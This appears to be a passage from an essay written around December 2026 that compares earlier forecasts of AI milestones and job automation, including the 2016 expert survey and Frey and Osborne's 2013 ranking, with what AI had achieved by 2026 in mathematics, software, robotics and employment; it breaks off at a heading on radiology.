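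The scale of the October release is also relevant to the word "routinely". In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 as fully solved and 27% as solved in special cases. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal at the frontier of mathematics.

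AI can now regularly produce theorems good enough for a top journal, which is a fair reading of "routine". The success rate was about 9%, but these were open problems, and no mathematician solves that share of the famous questions in every field. Leech and colleagues thought at least three of the results were important enough for a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics.

### Who chooses the theorem?

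That leaves "generating the theorems to prove", where the evidence is weakest. People supplied the 4,000 problems, and Bernhard Riemann supplied the hypothesis.

AI does come up with theorems, but as steps towards a goal that a person has set. OpenAI's model proved that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions, a version of a question David Hilbert posed in 1900. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release.

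An episode from August 2026 comes closer to the survey's wording. Anthropic reported that when a staff member asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, Claude failed but improved a bound on a related question. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Axios (*AI is changing math*, 2026) that this was "interesting mathematical research" rather than solving specific problems that people feed into a system.

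Other mathematicians think that choosing what to work on is still a human strength. Cai Yunfeng, a researcher at a Beijing mathematics institute, told Beijing Daily that AI can try to propose conjectures but may be unable to judge which questions are worth studying. In the same article, *人工智能批量解题?* (2026), his colleague Zhu Bin, who is more enthusiastic about AI, said it could not yet carry out a whole research project independently.

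The milestone requires AI to generate theorems that a top journal would publish, but it does not strictly require good taste in research questions. It also counts as met if a leading lab could build such a system within a year. On that reading, AI has probably met it or is about to. Someone who insists that AI must choose important new questions without help could still disagree. Even so, the researchers had expected the proofs themselves to take another 40 years.

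The researchers' median forecasts gave theorems a 10% chance by 2026 under one wording of the question and 5% under the other, and a 10% forecast should come true one time in ten. Later forecasts were also too late. As recently as July 2026, forecasts on Metaculus put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before Alpöge's announcement they put it in 2035. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. People who had seen AI win Olympiad gold still expected a proof to take much longer, so it would be unfair to single out researchers who made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed.

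### The milestones in December 2026

The table lists 16 of the milestones in the order the researchers expected. Statuses dated February 2023 are Levermore's verdicts. AI has improved greatly since then, so it may now be able to do tasks marked "not met by February 2023".

| Milestone | Median forecast, in years (date) | Latest status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 (2019) | Met by February 2023 | Levermore |
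| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players at least half the time | 5 (2021) | Not met by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee | 5.5 (2021) | Not met by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Do phone banking as well as human operators | 6 (2022) | Not met by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Translate as well as an unskilled bilingual person | 7 (2023) | Not met by February 2023; almost certainly met since | Levermore for 2023; a judgement for 2026 |
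| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | 7 (2023) | Met by GPT-4, in Levermore's later opinion | *Scoring forecasts* |
| Write simple Python code | 10 (2026) | Met by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Transcribe accented speech in a noisy place | 10 (2026) | Met by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 10 (2026) | Met by February 2023 | Levermore |
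| Compose and produce a song good enough for the US top 40 | 10 (2026) | Not met by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 10 (2026) | Not met by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 10 (2026) | Not met by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Decipher a newly discovered language from one parallel text | 20 (2036) | Not met by February 2023 | Levermore |
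| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 30 (2046) | Not met by February 2023 | Levermore |
| Match the best human entrants in the Putnam | 35 (2051) | Almost certainly met by 2026 | A judgement from results in Scientific American and Leech and colleagues |
| Prove top-journal theorems, including generating them | 50 (2066) | Proofs met in 2026; choice of theorems in dispute | Leech and colleagues; Dent; 北京日报 |

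The Python milestone was modest, since its example was quicksort, a standard method for sorting a list. Levermore judged that AI met the milestone years early. Critics objected that AI was supposed to work from only a description of a sorted list and some examples, whereas language models had already seen quicksort in their training data. Levermore thought the restriction applied to what the user gives the system. If the critics are right, nobody has really tested the milestone.

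Levermore had marked the school essay milestone as not met because he could find no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had earned high marks. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts* then asked ChatGPT for an essay about whaling and the industrial revolution, the survey's own example, and sent it to a friend who taught history. The teacher gave it 5 out of 9, a strong pass but not a high mark. Levermore replied that he thought GPT-4, a newer model, met the standard.

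In 2023, it was already debatable whether AI could translate as well as an unskilled bilingual person. Some readers thought ChatGPT could, while Levermore relied partly on bilingual friends who thought they could still do better. The standard is low and language models have improved since then, so AI very likely now meets it for most types of text in most popular languages.

The song and the bestseller are hard to judge for a different reason. Both need only be *good enough* to reach the charts, but actual sales also depend on publicity and on whether people want to buy something a machine made. A weak song by a famous singer might reach the top 40 while an AI song that is good enough sells nothing.

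### Language, code and mathematics compared with games and robots

The researchers expected AI to reach milestones in games and robotics somewhat sooner than those in language and code. The median forecast was 7 years for the ten milestones in games and robotics, and 10 years for the 14 in language and code, including the sorting task. By February 2023, AI had met seven of the 14 in language and code, but only one of the ten in games and robotics (poker). Levermore likewise concluded that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

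Some of the failures in games may have more to do with effort than ability. The researchers gave AI a 90% chance of beating the best players at new levels of Angry Birds within six years, and it had not publicly done so by early 2023. The game involves firing birds at towers of blocks, and a leading lab could probably have mastered it in a year if it had wanted to, but by then the labs were focused on language models. Under the survey's definition of feasibility, the forecast could have been right even if no one ever demonstrated it.

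The StarCraft result is more ambiguous. DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of human players in 2019, but the milestone required beating the best players at least half the time using only video of the screen. Other game milestones limited how much the AI could practice. To meet the Go milestone, AI had to beat the best players after training on no more games than they had played, which is perhaps 50,000 in a lifetime for a player like Lee Sedol. AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million. An AI could play better than any living person and still fail this milestone because it needs more games to learn.

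Lack of interest is a less convincing explanation for the unmet robotics milestones. A machine that folded clothes as fast as a shop employee would have obvious customers, and the researchers gave it a 90% chance within ten years. Yet by February 2023, no robot had publicly met the laundry, LEGO or racing milestones. The laundry forecast was already clearly wrong, because its median date had passed. The LEGO and racing milestones were not due until 2026, so missing them in 2023 did not count against the forecasts.

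Robots have had almost four more years to improve since that verdict, and some may now meet these standards. Even so, the researchers put 44.5 years between folding laundry and proving top-journal theorems, and that gap was wrong by about four decades. If a lab first demonstrated a good enough laundry robot the day after Levermore finished scoring, the robot preceded OpenAI's October 2026 theorems by less than four years. If no robot folds that well even now, mathematics came first and the researchers had the order backwards.

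The same reasoning applies to phone banking, StarCraft and every other milestone that AI had not publicly met by February 2023. The researchers expected AI to meet most of these milestones within ten years and to prove theorems long afterwards. AI met them at most a few years before it reached mathematics.

The researchers ranked tasks more accurately within a single field. In mathematics, they expected AI to match the best Putnam students 15 years before it could do original research. AI did reach gold-medal standard in the Olympiad first, but only about a year before it began proving major theorems in large numbers. In writing, they expected AI to answer simple factual questions before it wrote a good school essay, and to write the essay long before a bestseller. AI did answer factual questions first, and it wrote good essays long before 2046, but a bestseller could still come much sooner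 than they expected.

Tasks are easier to rank when one is clearly a harder version of another. Anyone who can do original mathematics at the highest level can probably do well in a student competition, so AI was always likely to do well in the competition first. Proving a theorem and folding laundry aren't related in this way, which makes them harder to rank. Nearly everyone can fold a shirt and very few people can prove a publishable theorem, but that turned out to be a poor guide to which would be harder for a machine.

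## Which kinds of work did AI reach first?

AI reached computer work first. It became useful for programming, writing and analysis at about the same time as for clerical tasks, and before robots could pick most fruit or lift a patient. Frey and Osborne had expected a first wave of automation to take both clerical and physical jobs, with creative and technical jobs following after a plateau. They were mostly right about clerical work, but mostly wrong about the order of the other jobs. The researchers in the 2016 survey expected AI to prove theorems decades after it could fold laundry. They made a similar mistake about occupations by predicting that surgery would be automated before their own research.

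For this comparison, AI has reached a kind of work when it can do a large part of that work, or when many people use it for the main tasks, even if employers still need just as many workers.

### How Frey and Osborne ranked 702 occupations

Frey and Osborne thought machine learning had enabled computers to take over more than routine tasks, which follow explicit rules. Economists used to think computers couldn't take over non-routine tasks, whose rules nobody could write down. In 2003 the economist David Autor and two colleagues gave driving through city traffic and reading a handwritten cheque as examples of non-routine tasks. Ten years later computers could do a good part of both, because they could learn from data.

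Frey and Osborne concluded that engineers could already automate almost any task for which they had enough data, unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks. The first was perception and manipulation, as robots struggled to pick out objects in a cluttered room, handle irregular ones and recover after dropping something. The second was creative intelligence. Programs could easily produce something new, but nobody could state precisely what made a new idea valuable. The third was social intelligence, because computers were poor at recognising emotions and worse at responding to them. Frey and Osborne did not expect computers to replace people within the next decade or two in jobs that depended heavily on any of these.

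They began the ranking by hand. They and a group of machine-learning researchers read the descriptions of 70 occupations in O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs. They gave an occupation a 1 if they thought the best existing equipment could do every one of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 if not. They labelled only the occupations they felt most sure about. Cashiers, paralegals and taxi drivers got a 1, while surgeons, lawyers and chief executives got a 0.

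They then took nine O\*NET scores for each occupation, which show how much it demands of the abilities behind the three bottlenecks:

- for perception and manipulation: finger dexterity, manual dexterity and time spent in cramped spaces;
- for creative intelligence: originality and knowledge of the fine arts;
- for social intelligence: social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others.

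On the manual dexterity scale, screwing in a light bulb is an example of a low level and open-heart surgery is an example of a high level.

Finally, they trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the label from the nine scores. It estimates a number *f* for each occupation and converts it into a probability:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

An *f* of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and an *f* of 2 gives about 88%. Frey and Osborne used a Gaussian process, a method that gives similar values of *f* to occupations with similar scores and does not require a straight-line relationship between the scores and *f*.

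They tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this with 100 random splits. Given one occupation they had labelled automatable and one they had labelled not automatable, it ranked the first as more automatable about 89% of the time. This shows that their labels followed a consistent pattern in the nine scores, but if they were wrong about which jobs machines could do, the classifier would have learned the same mistake.

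Frey and Osborne then applied their classifier to all 702 occupations, including the 70 they had labelled, and used its estimates in place of their labels. They had labelled waiters 0 (not automatable), but the classifier gave them a 94% probability of being automatable. They had labelled market research analysts 1 (automatable), and the classifier gave them 61%.

Frey and Osborne counted any occupation above 70% as high risk, which covered 47% of US employment in 2010. Another 19% was at medium risk, and 33% was at low risk, meaning below 30%. Telemarketers had the highest score at 99%, along with tax preparers, data entry keyers and people who sew by hand. Recreational therapists had the lowest at 0.3%, close to emergency management directors and healthcare social workers. Restaurant cooks were at 96%, writers at 4% and mathematicians at 5%. Computer programmers were at 48%, but software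 developers, who design programs as well as write them, were at 4% or 13% depending on the type of software.

Needing manual dexterity did little to keep a job out of the high-risk group, even though dexterity was supposed to be a bottleneck. High-risk occupations scored 36 for manual dexterity on average, compared with 22 for low-risk ones. For originality, the high-risk group scored 32 and the low-risk group 51. The ranking mostly separated jobs that need creative and social skills from jobs that do not, and it rated a lot of physical work as high-risk.

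### The survey's four occupations

Grace and colleagues asked some of the researchers they surveyed when it would be feasible to automate four jobs. One group estimated the number of years, and another estimated the chances. The table gives the median answers, from AI Impacts, next to each job's closest match in Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations.

| Job | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | Frey and Osborne's probability |
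|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 75% | 79% (heavy trucks) |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 30% | 60% | 92% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 5% | 20% | 0.4% (physicians and surgeons) |
| AI researcher | 50 | 0% | 1% | 1.5% (computer research scientists) |

Both sources forecast that AI would reach driving and selling well before surgery and research, but they differ on the order within each pair. Frey and Osborne gave salespeople a higher probability of automation than truck drivers, and researchers a slightly higher one than surgeons.

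Grace and colleagues combined both groups' answers and put the even chance at 2027 for truck drivers, 2031 for retail salespeople and 2053 for surgeons. In an early version of their paper, a breakdown by region appears to place truck driving further away than surgery. Its row labels are probably in the wrong order, because the numbers beside "truck driver" fit the paper's forecast for surgeons.

The 50-year estimate for AI research is not firm, because other people in the same survey gave a median of only 40 years for human-level AI, which by the survey's definition includes AI research. But with either wording of the question about jobs, the researchers expected machines to take over surgery long before they took over AI research.

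### Software and AI research

The forecasts look worst on software. In 2015, Gates called learning to code "safe for now". By 2023, an experiment had shown that programmers who used GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant that suggests code, finished a task 56% faster than those without it, and the least experienced gained most. By late 2026, the leading AI companies were relying on AI for most of their code and for more and more of their research.

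AI has not fully automated the job of an AI researcher, but the survey forecast for that job is already hard to reconcile with events. The typical respondent saw no chance of full automation by 2026 and a 1% chance by 2036. AI now does a substantial part of the work that researchers expected to be the hardest of the four to automate, while people still perform surgery, sometimes with robotic instruments that they control. On present evidence, AI research will probably be automated before surgery, though the forecast dates for both are still decades away.

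Frey and Osborne's text predicted the automation of programming better than their ranking did. They wrote that software engineering "may soon largely be computerisable", because programs could find bugs reliably and could eventually learn from large databases of code to write software that meets a person's specification. This is a fair description of what happened. Yet their classifier put software developers among the safer occupations, because the job scores highly on originality and none of the nine scores measures how much code there is to learn from.

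### Trucks, taxis and Gates's robots

Forecasters expected driving to be easy to automate. In 2013 Frey and Osborne gave taxi driving an 89% probability of being automated and thought engineers were about to automate farm vehicles, forklifts and cargo-handling vehicles. They reasoned that a car's computer could store maps of the whole road network, sensors were getting cheaper, and a computer could look in every direction at once without getting distracted.

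Ten years later, they found that companies had mostly deployed autonomous vehicles in controlled places such as harbours, mines and warehouses, and were testing robotaxis in cities from San Francisco to Shenzhen. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since extended it to several other American cities. The truck company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston without a driver in spring 2025, but within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at a truck manufacturer's request.

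The survey forecast that AI would be able to drive trucks within ten years, by mid-2026. That was roughly right for motorway driving on chosen routes, but probably too early for the whole job, which also includes city streets, bad weather and loading docks. The survey's date for retail selling, about the end of 2029, has not yet arrived.

In January 2015, Gates predicted that tasks such as picking fruit or moving a hospital patient "will be solved" within ten years, according to Design News. These tasks were still unsolved in January 2025. Robots could pick some crops in trials, but people still picked most fruit by hand, and nurses and porters still moved patients. Gates also said that robots would be used very extensively once they could see and move easily. Nobody can really test that claim yet, because robots don't meet that condition outside controlled settings.

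Robots were already doing work similar to both of Gates's examples when he spoke. Frey and Osborne had described hospital robots that carried food, prescriptions and samples, and a Spanish food company whose robots lifted lettuces from a conveyor belt and rejected the bad ones. These tasks suit robots because a hospital corridor is flat and wide, and a conveyor belt presents one lettuce at a time in a known place. But fruit hangs at odd angles behind leaves and bruises easily, and a patient is heavy and soft and may move unexpectedly. Gates seems to have underestimated how much harder it is to pick fruit or move a patient.

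He did better on software, since vision, speech understanding and translation did become very good within the ten years. But he wrongly expected robots' manual skills to improve as quickly, and he wrongly expected robots to master manual tasks before programming changed much.

### How later researchers changed the ranking

After ChatGPT appeared, economists began to rank occupations by their exposure to language models. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes a person, with no loss of quality. They used more than 19,000 tasks from O\*NET and collected one set of ratings from people and another from OpenAI's GPT-4.

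Each task fell into one of three main groups. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone would be enough, and it counts as 1 in the main measure. A task that would become exposed if someone built extra software around the model counts as one half, and an unexposed task counts as 0. An occupation's score is the average over its tasks.

About 15% of tasks were directly exposed to the models, rising to between 47% and 56% when software built around them was included. Frey and Osborne had considered many of the most exposed occupations safe. Human raters gave writers and authors an exposure score of 82.5%, and GPT-4 gave mathematicians 100%. Both groups had been at 5% or less in Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking.

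The relationship with pay and education also reversed. Frey and Osborne had expected computers to replace mainly low-skill, low-wage workers, but Eloundou and colleagues found that better-paid occupations tended to be more exposed. Among workers whose jobs usually need a bachelor's degree, 34.5% were in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed, compared with none of those whose jobs need little or no preparation, such as dishwashers.

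The two rankings measure different things, so the new one isn't simply a correction of the old one. Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could do an entire job, while Eloundou and colleagues asked whether a language model could speed up parts of it. A writer could therefore have 80% exposure and still be impossible to replace. Their study also left out robots, so manual work scores low almost by definition.

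Eloundou and colleagues compared the two rankings directly. With wages and several other measures held constant, occupations with a higher automation probability in 2013 had slightly *lower* exposure in the human ratings, by about 4 percentage points between the bottom and the top of Frey and Osborne's scale. Some of those other measures also capture manual and routine work, so this result is not a simple correlation between the two rankings. At most, it suggests that the 2013 ranking was little help in predicting which jobs language models would affect once the other measures were known.

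More recent estimates shift exposure further towards office work. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) used seven freely downloadable AI models to rate how exposed almost the same set of tasks was to the AI systems of 2026. The models read recent news and research about each task, broke the task into steps and judged which step took up most of the time. The researchers then adjusted the results to fit data on how people use Anthropic's Claude. In the table, a score of 1 means certain automation in the first column and full exposure in the other two.

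| Occupation | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | GPT-4's ratings, 2023 | Mouchel and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralegals | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Market research analysts | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Court reporters | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| Doctors | 0.004 (physicians and surgeons) | 0.48 (general paediatricians) | 0.05 (general paediatricians) |

Scores have fallen most since 2023 for work that is physical or happens live with other people. For paralegals and doctors, the 2026 scores are closer to Frey and Osborne's than to GPT-4's.

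Exposure also became more concentrated among the well paid. The best-paid fifth of workers had 2.8 times the average exposure of the worst-paid fifth in the 2023 ratings, and 4.9 times in the 2026 index. Part of this increase comes from the adjustment to Claude's users, who may not be typical. Without that adjustment the ratio was 3.9, and with the news and research also removed it was 2.9, so the size of the difference depends a lot on the method.

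The total number of exposed workers also depends on how tasks that need extra software are counted. If they count as half, the new index puts 30.1 million Americans in occupations with a score above 0.5, compared with 36.2 million in the 2023 ratings. If they count for nothing, the new index gives the higher figure, 8.6 million compared with 5.5 million. Mouchel and colleagues point out that no data can settle how much credit to give software that nobody has built yet.

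### What people use AI for

Records of use avoid some of these problems because they show what people do with AI instead of what they could do with it. Fortune (2026) reported on a study by the Anthropic economists Massenkoff and McCrory, who compared how people used Claude at work with what language models could do in theory. In business, finance, law, computing and office administration, AI could in theory help with most tasks, but people used it for only a fraction of them. According to *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary of the same study, workers in the most exposed jobs tend to be more educated and better paid.

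*Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) lists the occupations where Claude's users were most active. Computer programmers, software testers, market research analysts and financial analysts scored highly both in use and in the theoretical estimates. Data entry keyers were also near the top, with an observed exposure of 67.1%. Frey and Osborne had given them a 99% probability of computerisation, so their 2013 ranking holds up well for this kind of clerical work.

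These figures cannot show how far AI has reached into physical work, because they cover one company's chatbot and leave out robots. Mouchel and colleagues explain that the figures also rely partly on the 2023 ratings, so a task that GPT-4 rated as having no exposure counts as unused even when people use Claude for it. Although the figures are good evidence that programmers use AI a great deal, they are weak evidence that warehouse workers do not.

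### What Frey and Osborne said ten years later

In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne concluded that they had to some extent underestimated how much automation was possible in the near term for two of their three bottlenecks to automation. In 2013 they had thought that jobs needing social intelligence were safe, because chatbots could barely hold a conversation. By 2023 they thought AI could potentially do any task that a person could do remotely. They also accepted that it could do creative work that recombined existing ideas, such as plotting another Batman film.

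They still expected people to keep work that depends on meeting in person, having truly original ideas or handling objects in unpredictable places. A doctor who persuades a patient to take a medicine relies partly on trust built face to face. Their example of originality was Marcel Duchamp, who bought an ordinary porcelain urinal and presented it as a work of art. They doubted that any prompt could have led an AI from a collection of impressionist paintings to that idea.

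Frey and Osborne later said that jobs centred on complex perception and manipulation remained relatively safe, as they had judged in 2013. This overstates how well their original ranking held up. It gave roofers a 90% probability of automation and landscaping workers 95%, though neither group works in a predictable place. Their argument for construction was that prefabrication would make jobs such as roofing easier to automate by changing the work, but it has not put most roofers at risk so far.

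Frey and Osborne also made a new forecast in their reappraisal. They suspected that language models were already close to their limits, since companies had used much of the available text and training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. They argued that models trained on ordinary writing would compete with people of average talent and would be better at sequels than at original work. Three years later, AI was proving theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. A strict scorer might excuse the forecast, because it was conditional on there being no major breakthroughs, and AI companies have since found ways to improve models besides making them larger. But it was still wrong about what would happen next, and in the same direction as the 2013 ranking.

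### Why computer work came before physical work

Language models had far more to learn from than robots did. The internet contains more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes, and huge amounts of working code, all in a form that computers can process. No comparable record exists of how people use touch to handle a strawberry or a patient's shoulder. Frey and Osborne noted that even pictures of people taking pictures are rare online. Engineers can simulate physical scenes, but a simulation leaves out whatever its designers did not know or think to include.

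Many answers in software are also easy to check. A model can write a program, run it against a set of tests, see which ones fail and try again. A lab can repeat this millions of times on ordinary computers, and each failed attempt uses little computing time. Frey and Osborne had said in 2013 that computers do best where people can easily measure success. A robot learning to pick fruit, by contrast, has to practise in real time on real fruit, and it can break. It also has to succeed at thousands of slightly different picks each day and notice when it has dropped something.

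A mistake in the physical world can do much more harm than a reference invented by a chatbot, which the user can delete. A driverless car can kill someone, so it has to cope with rare events that hardly appear in its training data, such as a snowman in the middle of the road. This delays adoption, and also feasibility if the standard is to drive at least as safely as a person.

Robots are also slower and more expensive to deploy than software. An AI company can send a better model to millions of users overnight, while a better robot hand has to be manufactured, sold, installed and maintained. In 2013 an industrial robot with good vision and precise movement typically cost $100,000 to $150,000. Forecasters expected the price to halve within ten years, but buying even a cheap robot is a bigger commitment than subscribing to a chatbot.

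Physical automation advanced fastest where engineers could change the surroundings to suit the machine. The warehouse company Kiva, which Amazon bought in 2012, put bar-code stickers on the floor so that its robots could always determine their location. Similarly, cities replaced lamplighters by installing electric lamps, which they later controlled from substations, rather than by building robots that could climb ladders. A ranking based only on whether a machine can copy what a worker does will miss such changes, which is a good argument for Frey and Osborne's decision to let their experts consider how employers might simplify a job.

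This explanation fits the record well, but it is easier to give now than it would have been in 2016. Someone who can choose between data, ease of checking, safety and hardware can explain almost any order afterwards. Self-driving had plenty of data and good simulators but was still slow to arrive, so safety has to explain the delay. Conversation came early even though it is hard to check automatically, and the explanation for that has to be the amount of text available. A forecaster in 2016 would have needed to decide how much each factor mattered.

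### Did Moravec's paradox already imply this order?

Roboticists had known for decades that tasks that are hard for people can be easy for machines, and the reverse. In 1988 Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to get adult-level performance from computers on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills in perception or mobility. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has refined sight and movement in animals for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without effort and fail to notice how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and people find it hard partly because they are not very good at it.

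A forecaster who took Moravec's paradox seriously in 2016 would have doubted several of the rankings. Research mathematics and AI research resemble very hard intelligence tests, while surgery, fruit picking and laundry depend on sight and touch. The paradox suggests that machines might reach the research first, but the survey predicted the opposite order. The paradox also suggests that restaurant cooks should not be near the top of a list of jobs at risk.

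Moravec's paradox would have been much less useful in other cases. Moravec grouped perception with mobility, but AI made progress on perception first. Computers were already good at recognising images by 2015, and speech recognition improved soon afterwards, while robots still struggled to use their hands. The paradox also doesn't rank kinds of office work by difficulty, so it doesn't imply that AI would write advertisements before it could run a company. Nor does it imply that holding a conversation, which small children can do, would be one of the earlier successes.

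Moravec's paradox also gives no dates. For most of the period from 1988 to 2016, computers could not write a decent paragraph or do original mathematics, so a sceptic could reasonably have thought that the "easy" side of the paradox covered only narrow, formal problems such as checkers. On that reading, research and physical work were both a long way off, and the paradox gave no basis for predicting which would come first.

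Frey and Osborne listed perception and manipulation as one of their three bottlenecks, and they thought engineers were unlikely to solve it fully within a decade or two. They wrongly assumed that creativity and social skill would hold machines back for longer. Moravec's paradox was a good reason to question that assumption in 2013, but they could not have predicted from it how quickly language models would prove them wrong.

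## Did AI replace many workers before it became general?

By December 2026, AI could write software, draft contracts and prove new theorems, but it had not replaced workers in large numbers. US unemployment was 4.0%. The clearest change was that employers were hiring fewer people in their early twenties for some office jobs, and economists still dispute how much of that AI caused.

Many forecasters in 2014–2016 expected machines to take over ordinary jobs decades before general AI arrived. Whether they got the order wrong depends partly on the definition of general AI. Today's systems meet a loose definition, which would mean general AI came first, but nobody has yet built a system that meets the strictest definitions, so machines could still take over those jobs first.

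### Employment in the jobs once thought most at risk

If machines had been taking over ordinary jobs since 2013, employment should have fallen in the occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as most automatable. ITIF (2022), a Washington think tank that generally favours new technology, compared their scores with the change in each occupation's employment by the end of 2021. Employment had grown by 16.4% among insurance underwriters, who were given a 99% probability of automation, and fallen by 8.9% among recreational therapists, who were rated the least automatable. Occupations with higher scores did tend to do worse, but the correlation was only 0.26, which means the scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in employment change.

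Results from other countries are similar. Across 21 countries, employment grew by 6% between 2012 and 2019 in jobs at high risk of automation, compared with 18% in jobs at low risk. *Assessing the employment impact of technological change and automation*, a study for the EU's vocational training agency, also found that occupations considered automatable were more likely than others to shrink or grow slowly, though the average decline was 2%.

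The risk ratings therefore had some value, but slow growth is very different from mass replacement. The slow growth may also have had little to do with AI, because employers had been moving clerical and factory work to ordinary software, simpler machines and cheaper countries for decades before deep learning.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that newer AI has affected employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a Stanford Digital Economy Lab paper by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month up to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to language models, using ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, and followed employment from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

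The study found no widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment for young workers in the exposed occupations therefore ended about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

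Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many left or lost their jobs. The gap was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use AI to help them work. This is roughly what one would expect if AI were taking over the simpler work that companies used to give to new graduates.

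The Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet blamed interest rates instead in *Looking for the Ladder*. Advertised vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US Federal Reserve began raising rates and more than six months before ChatGPT came out. In software engineering and customer service, almost half of the fall in young people's employment that the Stanford team first reported had happened by June 2023, when few companies could have reorganised their work around an unreliable chatbot.

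They also pointed out that a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to young workers. Suppose a profession has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, and nobody joins or leaves for a year. The 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds join. Every other age group stays the same size, because younger colleagues move into it.

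Both points are good explanations for the early part of the decline but less convincing for the later part. The gap was 15% in July 2025 and had widened to 19% by June 2026, long after interest rates peaked. It also remained when Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded technology companies and adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates. According to SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs*, a review of the evidence by economists at another Stanford institute, the Brynjolfsson team's results with extra controls show no notable decline among entry-level workers until 2024. By then many more companies were using AI, and the models were much better.

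Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they adjust for education, some of the differences between occupations predate ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. AI probably explains part of the recent widening, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

There is similar evidence for freelancers, whom clients can stop hiring without laying anyone off. Advertisements for writing and coding work fell by about 21% on one large platform, according to FAI's *The Bottom Rung*. Worry about AI could also reduce hiring before AI can do the work. EIG's *Smells Like Teen Unemployment* distinguishes employers who have automated young people's tasks from those who are too unsure about the future to hire. Payroll records don't show which of the two caused a fall in hiring.

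### The US economy in late 2026

Any effect of AI on the whole workforce is small enough to be hard to detect. According to SIEPR, unemployment rose between 2022 and early 2026 by 0.77 percentage points among workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points among those in the least exposed fifth. Only 5% of firms told the Census Bureau that AI had changed how many people they employed, and as many of them reported increases as decreases.

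The jobs report for November 2026 was weak, but AI was not clearly the cause. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) reported that employers cut 6,000 jobs, when analysts had expected them to add about 90,000. Unemployment fell anyway, because about 178,000 people left the workforce. Some of the largest losses were in leisure and hospitality (31,000 jobs) and in transport and warehousing (13,000), where language models can do little of the work. Manufacturing gained 13,000 jobs, helped by investment in AI.

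Economists read the same report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics thought employers had stopped adding jobs because hardly anyone was left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak" and described an economy with little hiring and few layoffs. Either could be right even if AI had not replaced many people.

Productivity is a better test, because replacing workers should raise the output of each hour that people still work. If machines took over a tenth of all working hours in a year and total output stayed the same, output per hour would rise by 11%. It rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That matches the average annual increase since 1947, according to the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). AI may have raised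 productivity a little while something else held it back, but large-scale replacement would very likely show up in these figures.

Workers' share of income looks more like what one would expect from automation. In the third quarter, employees received 49.6% of gross domestic income as pay and benefits. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reported that 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Their share of business output, a different measure, was 52.8% in the second quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947.

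AI could be one cause, but labor's share has been falling since about 2000, long before companies used language models. In the latest fall, output per hour rose by 2.2% in the year to the second quarter, while hourly pay, after inflation, fell by 0.1%. Companies kept the difference, and profits per unit of output rose by 17.8% at non-financial corporations. High inflation and weak bargaining power could produce the same result even if AI replaced no workers.

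### Radiology: better machines and more radiologists

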